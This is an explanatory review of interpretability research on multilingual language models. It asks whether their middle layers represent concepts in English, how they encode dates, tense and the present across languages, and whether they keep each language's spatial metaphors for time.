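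### Is the shared space really English?

Most large models are trained on far more English than any other language, so the concepts that other languages share with English in these models might be English ones. The debate began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler and colleagues examined Llama 2 models with a technique called the **logit lens**. A model normally turns a hidden state into a next word only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to earlier layers. On simple tasks, the middle layers produced the English word first, and the word in the required language appeared only near the end. Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model worked with concepts that lay closer to English than to other languages, not that it translated everything into English.

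In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for a stronger English bias. They applied the lens to four models while the models wrote whole sentences. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a calm lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared in the output. The grammatical words *le* and *du* did not pass through English. Mandarin gives a clearer count because none of its words are spelled as in English. When the models wrote Mandarin, about 71 per cent of words passed through English in Gemma-2-27B, compared with 41 per cent in the more multilingual Aya-23-35B.

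Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Directions computed from English sentences worked better than those from other languages, even the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the space were language-neutral, directions from all languages would work about equally well.

### Why an English word need not mean an English concept

The lens can only display tokens from the model's vocabulary, and no token represents a concept independently of language. It therefore displays a word from some language even when the hidden state favours none. A small calculation shows how that word can be English.

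Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first shows how strongly WATER is present, and the second is positive for French and negative for English. Each word also has two numbers. To score a word, the model multiplies each number in the state by the word's corresponding number and adds the results. Let the numbers for "water" be (1.2, −0.5) and those for *eau* be (1, 0.5). A state of (1, 0) contains WATER and no sign of either language. It gives "water" a score of 1.2 and *eau* a score of 1, so the lens displays "water". If a later layer then adds 0.5 to the second number, "water" scores 0.95 and *eau* scores 1.25, and the model writes *eau*. The lens would show an English stage even though the model never represented anything as English.

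In this example, the model produces the English word because that word is more strongly connected to the concept, which could easily happen in a model trained on more English. Anthropic's researchers found such a difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose shared features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. They describe the model's representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

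The steering results are harder to dismiss, because steering changes what the model does. But an English direction could work better because the model is best at English and so represents the topic with less noise. Körner and colleagues' results with Russian and Chinese answers are also evidence against the model having to go through English, since states from other languages worked at least as well as English ones. That test somewhat favoured the other languages, because it compared an average over many language pairs with a single English prompt.

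Some of Schut and colleagues' own results are consistent with models representing a concept in a form shared across languages and adding the language to it. Directions for the same topic were fairly similar across languages. The researchers also mixed the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch in varying proportions. The model could generally still answer "Ottawa", about as accurately as expected from its accuracy in the two languages. The mixture affected which language it answered in, though it tended to answer in English.

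An English concept would have the boundaries that English gives it. Russian, for example, has two everyday words for blue. If a model merged their meanings into a single BLUE in its middle layers and had to recover the difference later from context, it would be using an English concept. If it kept the meanings separate, "blue" on the logit lens would be only the nearest label. Words such as "book" and "lemon" can't be used to test this, because most languages have words that cover much the same things.

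### Models with other dominant languages

A language model can develop a shared space in its middle layers without training on English. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and it showed the same rise and fall in multilingual features as their other models, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. English can still influence the shared space. As they raised the share of English in their other models' training data, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77 to 84 per cent. But the other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89 per cent, than any of them did with English, which would be unexpected if the models were translating each language into English.

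When a model's main language is not English, that language can take over the role English usually has. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to three models as they translated from English into Chinese. In Llama 3.1-8B, which was trained mostly on English, English words dominated until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, an older Llama model with extensive further training on Chinese, Chinese words dominated most layers. In Aya-23-8B, which learned from a more balanced mixture of languages, English was the strongest of several languages that appeared in the later-middle layers. These included Japanese, which was not part of the task.

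The presence of Japanese may be partly due to its writing system. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so it can be hard to tell which language a token belongs to. Jinnai (2026) ran into this problem in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* and could only count tokens as English or non-English.

Jinnai tried to train Qwen-3-8B to write out its reasoning in Japanese by rewarding it for doing so, but after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 reasoning samples contained any Japanese. A version that had already received extra training on Japanese text learned to do it within a few hundred steps, and then reasoned in Japanese even when the question was in English.

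Jinnai then compared that model with the Japanese-trained version it came from, which usually reasoned in English on English questions. Their lens readings were similar through most of the layers and diverged in the last few, where one moved towards English and the other away from it. This suggests that a model can change the language it writes its reasoning in without reorganising its middle layers. The evidence is limited because the measurement covered only the first token of the reasoning and, as Jinnai notes, the lens does not show what causes the output.

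### Thought beyond any language

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, reject the idea that models think in English. They examined 20 open models in Chinese, English, Thai, Swahili, French and German. In each model, they looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changed how the model processed a language. They define a neuron as a single row or column in one of the model's tables of learned numbers. They classed neurons that mattered in all six languages as shared, and those that mattered in fewer than six as exclusive. Each kind made up about 0.3 per cent of all neurons.

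Within a series of models, such as three successive versions of Qwen, later versions had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons, and this ratio rose with performance in several languages (an average correlation of 0.92). Shared neurons also became more important for predicting text, as measured by the harm from removing one compared with removing an exclusive neuron.

Chen and colleagues' finding that models increasingly rely on shared neurons agrees with Anthropic's finding about size, but their results don't show what those neurons do, so calling the trend "abstract thought" goes beyond the evidence. A neuron that matters in every language may do something basic, such as keep the numbers in a hidden state within a workable range. "Exclusive" is also misleading, because their formula counts a neuron as exclusive even if it matters in five of the six languages.

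The middle layers still carry information about which language a text is in. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of six models to identify which of five languages a sentence was in. Averaged over layers, the probes were right 93 to 96 per cent of the time in five models and about 86 per cent in the sixth, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Accuracy jumped after the first layer and mostly stayed high. Dumas and colleagues' model likewise determined the output language before the word. The three stages therefore describe what happens to a concept, while information about the language is present throughout.

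Kim and Lee also report that the direction for Chinese aligned with Chinese tokens about four times as well in models trained on a lot of Chinese text (16.4 per cent, against 3.9 per cent in the others). They conclude that the mixture of training text shapes the geometry. But the models also have different vocabularies, and a vocabulary with more Chinese tokens would raise this score even if the geometry stayed the same.

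The evidence fits a shared space in which languages occupy different positions and concepts are often easiest for the model to turn into English words. It does not support the idea that models must translate into English before they can process a concept. It is still unclear whether the concepts themselves divide up meaning the way English does.

### Nouns, large languages and small models

Dumas and colleagues used words for things that people can draw, and they point out that more complex concepts might behave differently. They mention the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, as a concept that belongs to one language. Körner and colleagues included abstract words such as "poverty", but they also tested only nouns, and only by translating single words. A model could use the same concept of poverty to translate the word between two languages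 and still draw different conclusions from a paragraph about poverty in each.

These experiments also leave out the languages that would be most informative about time. They concentrate on European languages, Chinese and a few others with plenty of text, and none of them includes Aymara. The results for Swahili and Serbian suggest that models connect a language to the shared space less reliably when they have less text in it. If a model didn't show the Aymara mapping, it could therefore be because it had applied English concepts to Aymara, or because it knew too little Aymara to have learned the mapping.

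The swapping experiments also used open models that are far less capable than current ones, and Körner and colleagues' main model has only 1.7 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Sharing across languages rose with model size and with each generation, so current models may well share more. They might still represent some things differently in each language, because a larger model also has more room to store those differences.

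The most serious gap is that the best evidence for shared concepts comes from nouns, while languages place time in space largely through small relational words such as "before", "ahead" and "behind". Schut and colleagues found that prepositions and similar words rarely passed through English in Llama and Aya, and Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for determiners, such as "the", were mostly specific to one language. The words that put next year in front of an English speaker and behind an Aymara speaker may therefore belong to a part of the vocabulary that languages share much less.

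## How models represent time in different languages

The phrase "next year" refers to a calendar date, places it in the future, and in many languages calls for a particular verb form. A model could share its representation of one of these across languages and keep the others separate. Researchers have mostly studied the three in separate experiments, beginning with dates.

### Reading a date from a name

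Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models English names that contain no date, such as "Cleopatra" or "Stephen King's It", and newspaper headlines from 2010 to 2020. They trained linear probes to predict when the person died, the work came out or the headline was published. In the largest model, the probes' R² on new items was 0.835 for historical figures, 0.885 for songs, films and books, and 0.746 for headlines. More flexible probes were hardly more accurate, so the dates seem to lie roughly along a straight line.

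A probe could score well even if the model had no timeline. If the model had only a separate feature for each century, the probe could learn from its labels to attach 1500 to one feature and 1600 to another, and the order would come from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with a century of people missing and tested them on that century. They measured each item's error as the share of items whose predictions fell closer to its correct date than its own prediction did, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Leaving out a decade of songs, films and books raised it from 0.105 to 0.122. Features for single centuries could not produce this result, although Gurnee and Tegmark note that a hierarchy of features with other boundaries still might.

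They also found a neuron in the smallest model that tracked release dates. When they fixed it at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a well-known song, film or book was written. At least part of the signal therefore affects what the model writes.

These results concern English names and the order of dates. A model can place Cleopatra before Dante without representing that both lived in the past.

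### Years in five languages

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) extended the study of dates to English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. Its test, MultiTempBench, contains 15,000 questions about adding to dates, converting time zones and relating events to dates. Native speakers checked the translations. Most models did much worse in Hausa than in English. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 66.7 per cent of the English questions correctly and 41.3 per cent of the Hausa ones.

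To look inside the models, the researchers took the years from 1990 to 2024 and averaged each year's hidden states over three ways of writing a date. For each language, they fitted a probe of the form

estimated year = W·h + b,

where h is the averaged hidden state, W is a list of weights and b is a constant. They call the R² of this fit **temporal linearity**, and they calculated it for months and days as well. Models with higher overall linearity tended to answer more questions correctly in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The correlation was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and nearly absent in Hausa (0.10).

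In Hausa, accuracy in date arithmetic was more closely tied to how the tokeniser split dates. Gemma 3's tokeniser splits the month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. The correlation between this kind of splitting and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and only −0.17 in English. Bhatia and colleagues stress that all this evidence is correlational. A generally better model might represent years more neatly and answer more accurately without one causing the other.

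The linearity scores may also be too high. The data covered only 35 years per language, while a hidden state has a thousand numbers or more. An unconstrained probe with that many weights could fit the 35 points exactly, even with the years shuffled. Gurnee and Tegmark guarded against this by testing on centuries and decades left out of training, but Bhatia and colleagues do not mention setting any years aside.

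Probes fitted separately to each language could all score perfectly even if the languages did not share a time axis. Suppose a model has two numbers per hidden state and counts years from 1990. It represents 2000 as (10, 0) in English and (0, 10) in Hausa. A probe fitted to either language would have an R² of 1 on that language. But the English probe uses only the first number, so it would date every Hausa year to 1990. Similarly, adding (5, 0) to a hidden state would move an English date forward five years but leave a Hausa date unchanged.

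Researchers could test for a shared axis by applying the English probe to Hausa, or by measuring the angle between the two languages' directions from earlier to later. Bhatia and colleagues define each language's direction as the average step from one year to the next, but they compare the languages visually, using two-dimensional plots of a Qwen 3 model's hidden states at five depths. At layer 7, the languages lie apart. By layer 21, the English, German and Chinese years form nearly straight paths, while the Hausa years remain bunched together. At layer 27, the languages separate again.

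This sequence resembles the three stages that other researchers found with nouns, and Hausa again seems less well connected than languages with more text. But flattening discards most of the dimensions, so paths that look parallel in the plot may point in different directions. A date such as 2023-07-03 also looks the same in all five languages, so some of the agreement comes from the shared format.

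The probes covered only years in the Gregorian calendar. A harder test would use a calendar that counts years differently, such as the Japanese calendar, which restarts its count with each new emperor. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) reports that leading models and models trained mainly on Japanese could handle basic conversions, but that most models struggled with harder tasks and gave inconsistent answers. These results are about behaviour, so they don't show whether a model has a second axis for Japanese years or converts them to Gregorian ones.

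### Weekdays, months and the order of a text

Unlike years, weekdays and months repeat, and several studies have found that models arrange them in a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" with the mechanism it uses to add ordinary numbers, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. The features involved repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, which suits decimal arithmetic, and not every 7 or 12. Patching hidden states between plain sums and questions about months or weekdays changed the answers in predictable ways, which supports the claim that both tasks use the same mechanism.

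*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues against the idea that models represent the weekdays as a continuous ring. On such a ring, late Monday night should lie closer to Tuesday than Monday morning does. The study tests this in three models by varying the hour in sentences about each weekday, with phrases such as "notably dusty on Monday" as controls. Both studies give reason for caution when comparing languages by the shape their time words form in a model, because the model may not compute with that shape. Mandarin would be a useful language for repeating them because it names its months and most of its weekdays by number.

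Harrasse and colleagues compared languages by having their small models continue the list "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday" in all five training languages. The languages again shared features mainly in the middle layers. But the researchers regard calendar terms as mostly memorised, and a model can recite the days without representing how far apart they are.

Models also track the order of the items they read. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) finds linear directions inside attention blocks along which the items in a text line up from first to last. This is sequence time without dates, and it would be a good candidate for a representation that all languages share, because every text has an order.

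### Where a model places the present

To represent deictic time, in which "last year" means a different year every January, a model needs some kind of now.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for one by asking 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. They compared the ratings with a formula in which distance depends on a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, it is

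distance = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||.

For years on opposite sides of R, the formula adds the two logarithms. With R = 2025 and base-10 logarithms, the distance between 2015 and 1925 is log 100 − log 10, or 1. The years 1825 and 1735 are also 90 years apart, but the distance between them is log 290 − log 200, or about 0.16. The formula therefore places remote years closer together, much as people notice a small difference between two light weights more easily than between two heavy ones.

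In most of the models, this formula predicted the ratings better than formulas that treated years as ordinary numbers or as strings of digits. When the researchers wrote "number" instead of "year" in the prompt, ordinary logarithms did best in most models. Probes found a similar pattern in the hidden states. Early layers mainly contained the numerical distance between two years, and distances from 2025 became easier to read in later layers, especially in the Qwen models.

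However, Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference year instead of fitting it to the ratings. They estimated the reference year separately by finding where each model rated neighbouring years as least alike. The estimate was fairly clear in only five models, and it ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

The squeezing may also come from differences in how much text there is about each year. Li and colleagues found that three embedding models, which convert a phrase into a single point, also squeeze the distant past and the distant future. Writers describe recent years in far more detail than 1600 or 2400, so a model could separate recent years more finely without treating any of them as the present.

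A model would show deictic time more clearly if its "now" could move to a different date. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, gave four models timelines from Wikipedia with the names of people and events removed. They told each model a current time, such as 1905, and asked how close an event was to it. All four gave their highest ratings to events at the stated present. Ratings fell gradually towards the past and more steeply towards the future. For events more than 50 years away, ratings became erratic in Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini but stayed near zero in Qwen3-30B.

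The models could have produced most of this pattern by subtracting one date from another, since the prompt supplied the present and the timeline supplied the dates. The steeper fall towards the future is harder to explain that way. Zhang and Rayz measured only the models' answers, so their study cannot show whether a model had moved an internal present or only subtracted the dates.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that these can come apart. They gave models the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the next verb. "Was" implies that 1960 has passed, while "is" or "will" implies that it has not. The first year for which present and future verbs together became likelier than past ones was the present implied by the model's grammar. Across 13 models that had not yet received further training as assistants, it differed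 from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

In one of these models, OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction that linked the year in a prompt to the tense of the verb. When they copied the position along this direction from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the model changed the tense to match the copied year. This worked at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22. In early layers, it also worked with positions copied from four-digit numbers that were not years, so the direction is not specific to time in those layers.

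The present implied by the models' verbs was hard to change. When a prompt said that it was some other year, models gave that year as the current one in 94.6 per cent of 351 cases, but the point at which their verbs switched from past to present tense moved to that year in only 1.7 per cent. A model told that it is 1985 may give that year when asked but still write "In 1990 there was". Further training on text with shifted dates moved the switch to the intended year in only one of eight models. So even within English, a model can state one current year while its verbs imply another, and the ratings that Zhang and Rayz collected may reflect only the present it can state.

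These three studies used English prompts. The year a model treats as the present when choosing verb tenses seems to come from how years and tenses occur together in the training text, because it shifted when OLMo2's developers switched to a newer mixture of text. If the choice of tense in each language depends on that language's own texts, a model could place the present earlier in a language whose texts are older. The experiment would be easy to repeat in German or Spanish, but it would need a different design in Thai, whose verbs have no tense.

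### Tense across eight languages

Tense is the only part of deictic time that researchers have compared between languages inside a model. In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1 8B in eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. They covered only the simple past, present and future, which place an event relative to the moment of speaking, and not forms such as "had eaten", which place it before another event.

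They generated sentences that differed only in tense, such as "We lacked sufficient information", "We lack sufficient information" and "We will lack sufficient information". Their probes read the hidden state only at the main verb, not at the auxiliary. The token "lack" is identical in the present and future sentences, so a probe can tell them apart only if the hidden state includes information from "will". The sentences used for the probes did not contain words such as "yesterday" and "tomorrow".

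A probe trained on one language worked best on others from the same family, and transfer peaked around layer 25 of 32. Transfer was strong among Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and somewhat weaker with French. Most languages transferred poorly to Hindi and Thai. When the researchers trained a probe on seven languages and tested it on the eighth, it recognised the past tense best. In the Romance languages, its performance on the present and future fell towards chance.

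The weaker results for the future may have a grammatical explanation. English and German form the future with a separate word, "will" or *wird*, while the Romance languages usually mark it in the verb ending, as in French *parlera*, "will speak". A probe that reads only the main verb therefore gets this information in different forms. Thai differs even more, because its speakers leave the verb unchanged and place events in the past with words such as "already" or "yesterday". Poor transfer to Thai shows that the model represents Thai grammar differently, but it may still use the same concept of the past for Thai.

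Tumurchuluun and colleagues then used activation patching to see which layers could restore a scrambled tense. The output of the attention blocks around layer 16 helped most in all eight languages, so the model handles tense at a similar depth in each. But each restored state came from the same sentence, so no states were patched from one language into another. The languages could still use different directions within the same layer.

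Their steering experiment did cross languages. They selected sparse features for each tense using English, then strengthened these features while the model filled in blanks in English or German. For example, it had to choose between "barks", "barked" and "will bark" after "Yesterday, the dog". The table gives the percentage of correct German answers when the researchers made the features five times as strong at layers 15 and 16.

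| English features strengthened | German past | German present | German future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 60 | 44 |
| Past | 67 | 59 | 44 |
| Present | 53 | 72 | 38 |
| Future | 56 | 69 | 36 |

The features for the past and present improved answers in the matching German tense. The features for the future made German future answers worse and German present answers better. German speakers often use the present tense for tomorrow's events, so the model might have received a signal for the future and expressed it in the present tense. But the same features also raised the score for the English present from 39 to 48 per cent, which suggests that they were not specific to the future.

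Brinkmann and colleagues found more sharing between languages, including for the past tense. Method may explain some of the difference. Brinkmann's team added up the hidden states of every token in a sentence, so their probes could use auxiliaries and words such as "yesterday", while Tumurchuluun and colleagues' probes had only the verb. A model could easily use the same signal across languages to represent that a whole sentence is about the past and still mark individual verbs in language-specific ways.

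The two studies agree most on the past. The evidence of a common direction for the future is weak even between English and German, which are closely related.

### Historical periods in English and Chinese

In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about time across languages, that models organise history by a universal geometric logic shared by English and Chinese. They divided the history of each language into four periods.

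| Period | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 450–1150 | 12th century BC to 3rd century AD |
| Middle | 1150–1500 | 4th to 12th century |
| Early Modern | 1500–1700 | 13th to early 20th century |
| Modern | 1700 to present | Early 20th century to present |

The simplest method is to have a model answer the same questions as a person from each period would, then subtract the average hidden state for the modern answers from the average for the older ones. The most elaborate method mixes in average hidden states from real historical texts and fits a smooth curve through the periods. Steering a model along the resulting directions can change both the style and the content of its answers. When asked in Chinese how one should live, a model steered towards Old Chinese recommended filial piety and reverence, and quoted the *Book of Rites* in classical prose.

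To test whether the languages share these directions, the researchers steered prompts in one language with directions from the other, both before and after Procrustes alignment rotated one language's directions onto the other's. They scored the people, inventions and other things the model named. **Leakage** is the share that came after the intended period, and **precision** is the share that did not.

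| Model and method | Leakage, original | Leakage, rotated | Precision, original | Precision, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, averages | 0.450 | 0.701 | 0.310 | 0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, curve | 0.168 | 0.196 | 0.275 | 0.371 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, averages | 0.111 | 0.150 | 0.492 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, curve | 0.124 | 0.204 | 0.583 | 0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, averages | 0.411 | 0.474 | 0.396 | 0.289 |
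| Gemma-2-9B, curve | 0.454 | 0.542 | 0.227 | 0.178 |

If the two histories had the same shape and differed only by a rotation, rotating the directions should have helped. In Qwen2.5-14B, rotation made steering with the simple averages fail, a result An, Liu and colleagues call catastrophic. They rely mainly on the curve, which did much better in the same model. But in Llama and Gemma, rotation made the curve's results worse on both measures. The scores also varied widely between answers, with standard deviations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4.

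The paper is unclear about what the "original" columns compare. The text describes them as steering with the other language's directions, but the example in one caption applies an English direction to an English prompt. If the original directions came from the prompt's own language, they would be a baseline, and some loss after rotation would be expected.

The low leakage scores are also less impressive than they look. Leakage and precision should add up to 1, because everything the model names is either later than the intended period or not. For the curve in Qwen2.5-14B, they add up to 0.44 before rotation and 0.57 after it. The most likely reason is that many answers named nothing the researchers could date. Archaic verse about snow, for example, doesn't mention telephones, but that isn't evidence that the model knows when telephones appeared.

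The geometry is based on only four periods per language. The alignment uses the three directions from Modern to each older period, in a space of several thousand dimensions, so a rotation could fit them well even if the two histories were unrelated. The researchers also tested the rotation on the same periods they used to fit it. They could have held out the Middle period, for instance, and checked whether a rotation fitted on the others predicted it. Smoothness is also weak evidence, because a smooth curve can pass through any four points.

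The matched periods also cover different dates. Old English and Old Chinese do not overlap, and Early Modern Chinese continues for two centuries after Early Modern English ends. A rotation that maps one Old period onto the other therefore matches the earliest recorded stages of the two languages. It might reflect a shared direction for "archaic", but it cannot reflect a shared representation of calendar dates.

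The clearest problem is that the directions encode the language as well as the period. When the researchers steered a modern Chinese prompt with an Old English direction, the model answered in Old English. A time direction independent of language should have produced classical Chinese, just as Dumas and colleagues' swaps changed the noun but not the output language.

An, Liu and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of a period from its style by subtracting the main directions along which old and modern wording differed. After this, the curve worked slightly better on average in Qwen2.5-14B, with leakage falling from 0.193 to 0.169. But leakage rose for the Old period, and in Gemma average leakage rose from 0.276 to 0.359. Some knowledge of the period therefore seems to remain without the style, at least in some models, but the experiment did not test whether this knowledge is the same in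 English and Chinese.

### Past and future, or only dates

Most of these results don't depend on whether the models represent a present. Cleopatra's place on a timeline, the path from 1990 to 2024, and the sum of August and six months all concern dates or their order. The historical directions run from old styles to modern ones and include no future. If English and Chinese turned out to share all of this, it would support a common core of sequence time, which human communities also seem to share.

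The studies of year ratings and of the verbs after "In 1960 there" concern past and future relative to the present, and the verb experiment shows that a date can cause a model to treat an event as past. But those studies covered only English. Only the work on tense both addresses past and future relative to the present and compares a model's internal representations across languages. It gives reasonable support for a shared representation of the past, weaker support for a shared representation of the future, and little information about languages that express past or future without changing the verb.

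## Whether models keep each language's own metaphors

A model could represent "later" the same way in English and Aymara but still link it to the front in English and to the back in Aymara. Apparently no one has published an experiment that tests for such a link in Aymara, Mandarin or any other language that can put the past in front. Zhang and Rayz introduce their work on a model's "now" with spatial metaphors such as an approaching summer, but they tested only English prompts about dates.

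Several recent studies cover part of the question. What they can tell us depends on which of three abilities they measured.

### Explaining, using and reasoning

A model can **explain** the Aymara metaphor if it can translate *nayra mara* literally as "front year" and give its meaning as "last year". It could learn this from an English article about Aymara.

A model can use the metaphor if it puts *nayra* and *qhipa* in the right places in Aymara. It might have learned these as set phrases, much as English speakers say "before lunch" without picturing one thing in front of another.

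A model **reasons through** the metaphor if the link between time and space affects a conclusion that the model couldn't get from a set phrase. Suppose a woman in a story talks about her childhood and her plans, pointing ahead of her for one and over her shoulder for the other, and the model has to say which gesture went with her childhood. If it reasons through each language's metaphor, it should choose the gesture ahead when the story is in Aymara and the gesture over the shoulder when it is in English.

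A model may have one of these abilities without the others. The models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested could rate abstract words for bodily experience when asked, but they drew on bodily experience much less than people do when answering freely.

### Metaphors on request

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked one Gemini 3 model to complete sentences about time, death, success, family and freedom, such as "Time is like ...". Each prompt either asked for a metaphor grounded in the culture of the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no culture. They collected 20 answers for each combination of concept and cultural condition, 600 in total, and used an embedding model to convert each answer into a point.

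The model produced some culture-specific metaphors. For death in India, 17 of the 20 answers described a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. For death in China, most described a leaf returning to its roots.

For time, the answers with no culture named were on average closer to the American answers than to the Indian or Brazilian ones, but not significantly closer to the American answers than to the Japanese or Chinese ones. Chang and colleagues call this kind of pattern Western defaultism. It was not consistent, because for success these answers were closer to the Japanese ones.

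All the answers were in English, so the experiment varied the culture in the prompt but not the language. The distances are also weak evidence about direction, because an embedding model would place a river far from a clay pot whether or not either image put the future in front.

### A shared direction for figurative language

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, studied how models use figurative language without being asked to. They gave four models a plain image caption and an instruction to continue it. They worked in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. To find a steering direction for metaphor in one language, they subtracted the average hidden state for literal captions from the average for metaphorical sentences. They did the same for idiom, irony and sarcasm, then added each direction while the model was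 writing in another language. A second language model judged whether the result contained the intended figure of speech.

Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, steering raised the share of texts with the intended figure of speech from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent. The share rose most for metaphor, by 17.2 percentage points, and least for sarcasm, by 1.0. In one example, steering with a direction derived from German sentences led a model to describe a kitchen in English as "the heart of the home".

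To see how much of this effect the languages shared, Liu and colleagues split each language's direction in two. If v is the language's own direction and m is the average direction from the other languages, both scaled to length 1, the part of v that m does not account for is

r = v − (v · m)m.

They scaled r back to length 1 and steered with each direction in turn. The table covers one model, Qwen3-8B, and gives the percentage of texts with the intended figure of speech, averaged over the figures available in each language.

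| Language of the text | No steering | Own direction (v) | Other languages' average (m) | Remainder (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In English and Spanish, the other languages' average worked better than the language's own direction, and the remainder did not work at all. In Chinese and Italian, the remainder worked almost as well as the full direction, so the model may represent figurative speech in these languages partly in language-specific ways. The remainder could also reflect the particular sentences the researchers used for each language, since a direction computed this way can pick up genre and register too. In a check on English and Chinese, directions for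 a different figure of speech also raised the rate of the intended one.

The languages here share a tendency to be figurative. "The years ahead" and its Aymara counterpart are both metaphors, so a direction that makes text more metaphorical would make either one more likely. Finding how each language maps time onto space would require contrasting sentences that put the future in front with sentences that put it behind.

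### This plate and that plate

A model that kept each language's metaphors would presumably keep other spatial conventions too. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) tested one such convention, which differs between English and Chinese. In their test, two people stand at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit, one near each person and one in the middle. One person tells the other to eat "this plate" or "that plate", and the participant, who plays one of the two, says which fruit is left.

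The researchers collected answers from 320 native speakers. English speakers distinguished "this" from "that" more sharply, while Chinese speakers switched viewpoint more readily. When the participant's own character said "that plate", English speakers removed the far plate in 81.5 per cent of their answers, compared with 52 per cent for Chinese speakers. When the other character said "this plate", Chinese speakers took that character's viewpoint in 86 per cent of their answers, compared with 62.5 per cent for English speakers.

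Five models from 2025 did not reproduce either difference. They often answered that all three plates were still there, which people almost never did. The researchers conclude that the models showed no cultural differences and defaulted to an English way of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits that description, because how often it removed the expected plate differed by at most six percentage points between the languages.

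Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not fit this pattern. When the other character said "this plate" in English, 62 per cent of Claude's answers removed the plate beside that character. In Chinese, none removed that plate, and 60 per cent said it was the only plate left. Claude's answers depended heavily on the language, but moved away from what Chinese speakers say. Different answers in different languages are not enough to show that a model has learned the speakers' conventions.

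*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, a 2026 study, reports similarly mixed results for images. It prompted Chinese and American systems in both Chinese and English. Chinese prompts produced images with more objects, 10.7 on average against 8.9 for English prompts, as research on East Asian attention would predict. However, the spatial framing of the scenes did not follow the predicted pattern.

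### Whether the language changes the reasoning

Causes precede their effects in time, but languages differ in which of the two speakers usually mention first. According to *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Chinese speakers usually put the cause first, while English speakers commonly use either order. To test whether such habits affect a model's inferences, the researchers wrote 400 chains of three events in English and Chinese. In one, a toaster heats up, the bread toasts and an aroma spreads, and the model has to give the final result of the toaster heating up. A second version starts from the aroma and works back to the toaster.

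The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models they tested.

| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |

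The smallest Qwen model lost about 14 points in Chinese when the effect came before the cause, but under 3 in English. Its attention blocks also gave extra weight to the event at the start of a Chinese sentence, which is consistent with treating that event as the cause. This is the kind of result Whorf's defenders look for, because a habit of the language led to wrong conclusions.

The 7B, 14B and 72B Qwen models did slightly better in both languages when the effect came first, and a 32B version did so in Chinese but not in English. Mistral-7B, however, showed a larger drop in Chinese than in English, so that pattern is not confined to one model. Still, it looks more like a weakness of less capable models in unusual sentences than a lasting way of thinking in Chinese. The reversed sentences were also stilted in English. In one example, the aroma spreads "due to bread toasts".

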